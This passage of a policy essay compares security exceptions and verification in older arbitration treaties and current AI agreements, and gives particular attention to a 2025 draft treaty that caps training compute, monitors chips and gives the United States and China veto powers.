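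The agreement closes the gaps that let Britain or France stop a case under their 1903 treaty. A government can ask for a tribunal if 60 days of consultations fail. If the other side does not appoint an arbitrator, the head of the WTO can do so, or the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration if the head of the WTO is unavailable. The agreement supplies a standard question for the tribunal unless the two governments agree on another within 20 days, so neither can block the case by disputing the wording. The tribunal normally has 150 days to produce a first report.

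If the arbitrators reject the security plea and the government keeps its measure, the other party can ask for compensation and then suspend benefits of equal value. If they accept the plea, the other party probably gets nothing. One clause mentions "nullification or impairment", a trade law term for harm that may occur without a breach, but the article it cites for the meaning does not contain the phrase. Unless that clause provides a remedy, the other party could only negotiate or withdraw on six months' notice.

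Most military AI falls outside the agreement even without a security exception, because the agreement does not cover services that a government supplies in exercising its authority, information that it holds or that others hold for it, or most of what it buys. The interior ministry's travel records would also fall outside it, as government information.

### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

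A treaty against the most dangerous AI would have to cover the military and secret work that these agreements leave out. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, presents advanced AI as a threat to international peace and security and aims to prevent races between countries. A broad exception for national security could exclude most of what such a treaty is meant to cover.

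*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a later text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation whose staff think superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. It consists of fifteen proposed articles with a commentary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

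Their draft limits how much computing anyone may use to train an AI system. It bans most new training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a level that some models had already passed by 2025, and requires approval for runs of more than 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared and monitored building. The researchers calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

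#### Military use and secrecy

The draft has no exception for armed forces or intelligence agencies. They could keep using existing AI systems, but any large group of chips they owned would be monitored. Article VII allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues explain that this provision is meant as a compromise, because armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all.

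The main protection against abuse of this provision is that the chips at a site must be switched off if the treaty's technical body cannot be sure that the site is free of prohibited work. Similarly, a government that wants to run a medium-sized training project must let the body's staff read all the code and data under supervision, even if some of it is classified, and the body can refuse permission if they do not see enough. Under the draft, a government may therefore have to choose between keeping its secret and carrying on with the project, whereas the *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* lets it keep both its secret and its measure.

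The technical body can also make exceptions to the training limits, such as those for medical technology or self-driving cars. A government can ask for an exception but cannot grant itself one.

#### The two vetoes

An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, supervises the technical body. Either country can veto the body's decisions, and the Council needs both votes to take any action of its own. Training runs above the lower limit need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country can prevent a run from starting. Either can also block a surprise inspection of a suspected site, because the whole Council must agree to it.

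If Britain were suspected of hiding a group of chips, the United States and China could order an inspection, and Britain would have to open the site within 24 hours. Britain could reject particular inspectors but could not vote on the inspection. If the suspected site were in Nevada, the United States could vote against inspecting it, because the draft does not require a member to abstain in its own case. A finding that the United States had broken the treaty would also need the Council's agreement, and there is no court to appeal to. The draft contains no self-judging clause, but it gives the United States and China something close to one. They could also add an exception later, because amendments take effect once the Council agrees, even if the other parties do not.

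Even after a veto, China could use its own satellites and intelligence services, and the draft forbids the United States to interfere with them or hide its activities from them. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments. Each party must also protect people who report violations and offer them asylum.

Article XII also allows any party with credible evidence that another is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits to take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. It should normally try measures such as sanctions first, use no more force than necessary and publish its reasons. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, and the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

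A state can therefore judge for itself when to use force, whereas the exceptions of 1903 let governments decide when to refuse arbitration. This makes it much riskier to refuse an inspection. A mistaken suspicion could also lead one nuclear power to attack another, with no neutral body to examine the evidence first. The draft requires an accused government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, which is meant to leave time for an explanation.

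#### Leaving the treaty

The wording closest to "vital interests" is in the withdrawal clause. A party may leave if "it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", a phrase taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nobody can review that decision. But the party must give a year's notice and, during that year, disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment or place them under Council-approved control. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves.

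A great power that had decided to leave the agreement would be unlikely to hand over its chips. The researchers cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions. They suggest that governments could add stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

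### How far the parallel with 1903 holds

| Text and status | What it excludes | Who decides | Who can review the decision | What other parties may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-French agreement, 1903; no longer in force | Disputes over vital interests, independence or honour, or involving third parties | Each government, in practice | Nobody, unless both governments agree | Protest or negotiate |
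| Council of Europe convention, 2024; signed | National security activities and all national defence | The text does not say; each government, in practice | No tribunal under the convention; human-rights courts in some cases | Negotiate, complain at the Conference or leave |
| *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement*, 2020; in force | Measures and information connected with essential security | Each government | Arbitrators, probably for good faith only | Suspend benefits if the plea fails |
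| Draft by Scher and colleagues, 2025; a proposal | No security work outright, but sensitive sites may get lighter checks | The technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | The Executive Council, where either country can block a decision | Sanctions, sabotage or force |

In 1907 Germany complained that the draft treaty firmly bound governments only in minor matters. That complaint fits the Council of Europe's convention best where it deals with surveillance, one of the most serious problems. The preamble condemns the use of AI for "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", yet the security services that do much of a state's surveillance can claim the national security exemption. The convention still covers most of the subject, including AI in courts, schools, welfare offices and ordinary policing, which is far more than the minor subjects on the 1907 list.

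The comparison is weaker for the *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement* because its duty on AI is so slight. A government accused of ignoring the AI article would hardly need to invoke the security exception, since it could say that it had endeavoured to consider the principles. Philander Knox could likewise put off arbitration over the Panama Canal tolls without pleading a vital interest. The security exception could matter more for the agreement's firmer rules, such as its ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions.

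The Council of Europe's convention also differs from the 1903 agreement because it contains no duty to arbitrate. If the parties deleted the national security exemption, the neighbour in the example would have a stronger legal case against the interior ministry but still no tribunal to hear it. Removing the exceptions from the 1903 agreement would not have guaranteed arbitration either, because the parties still had to conclude a special agreement for each case. Independent review of security claims would therefore require changes to both the exemption and the article on disputes.

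The need for inspection is a bigger difference between the arbitration treaties and agreements on artificial intelligence. In most disputes before 1914, both governments knew the main facts and disagreed about what they meant. Britain would have known about the quarantine charge because its traders were paying it. The hardest part of dealing with a secret training run is finding out that it happened. A government that can keep inspectors away does not need to claim an exception, because nobody can show that it broke the agreement.

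But a treaty based on inspection can use much clearer tests than honour or vital interests. Scher and colleagues chose numerical limits partly because such limits prevent arguments about the meaning of words. They think data centres with 100,000 advanced chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000, while groups of fewer than 100 might be very difficult to detect. If a government claimed that a huge undeclared site was harmless, other governments would have some evidence to dispute the claim. Breaches of Bryan's treaties of 1913 and 1914 were similarly easy to recognise.

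The draft is weaker in one respect than the Taft–Knox treaties of 1911 as signed, under which American commissioners could help to overrule their own president. Under the draft, the American government would have to vote for an inspection of its own site.

### The arguments for keeping security exceptions

Supporters of such exceptions usually argue that important countries would not sign without them. SecurityWeek's trade-press article *The AI Convention* describes the Council of Europe's exemptions as "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". That is plausible, but the list of signatories cannot prove it, because it shows only that governments accepted the convention with the exemptions. The separate votes at The Hague in 1907 are better evidence, and they suggest that the exceptions gained the support of only a few extra governments.

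The European Commission notes that the exclusion of national defence follows the Council of Europe's Statute, which places defence outside the organisation's work, so at least this exclusion did not depend on a particular country's demands. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that the setting in which governments negotiated the convention affected its scope. The Statute is a good reason for the Council of Europe to leave military AI to others, but it does not explain why a treaty negotiated elsewhere should exclude it.

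Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and other countries with large economies or armed forces, to join only if the treaty suits their national security and economic interests. They therefore leave open which countries might later sit on the Executive Council, and they defend lighter checks at sensitive sites as making the treaty more acceptable. They also admit that different rules for different sites could reduce support if other countries thought them unfair. Britain or India might well object to inspections that the United States and China could veto for themselves.

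The researchers suggest that governments could also approach the full treaty in stages. The United States and China might begin with joint declarations, then exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems, leaving out the algorithms and trained models. They would test inspection methods before accepting binding limits. Secrets would have the most protection at the start, when the two governments trusted each other least. In 1904, some Dutch politicians favoured a similarly gradual approach to arbitration.

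Another argument, made by Scher and colleagues, is that no agreement can stop a party from taking action it thinks necessary for its security. They prefer to state the power openly, so that the treaty can forbid annexing territory, require a public explanation and specify when the action must end. Thomas Barclay had defended the escape clause of 1903 in much the same way, but that clause only allowed a government to refuse arbitration.

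A government might want an exception for itself and still refuse to sign a treaty that gave its rival the same exception, which is another reason to doubt that great powers would insist on exceptions in an agreement on AI. Under an arbitration treaty, France lost a chance to win its case if Britain refused to arbitrate over a vital interest. But if China exempted its military laboratories from limits on AI, the United States would have little reason to observe the limits in its own. Scher and colleagues made verification central to the draft because they assume that neither country would join without a way to check on the other.
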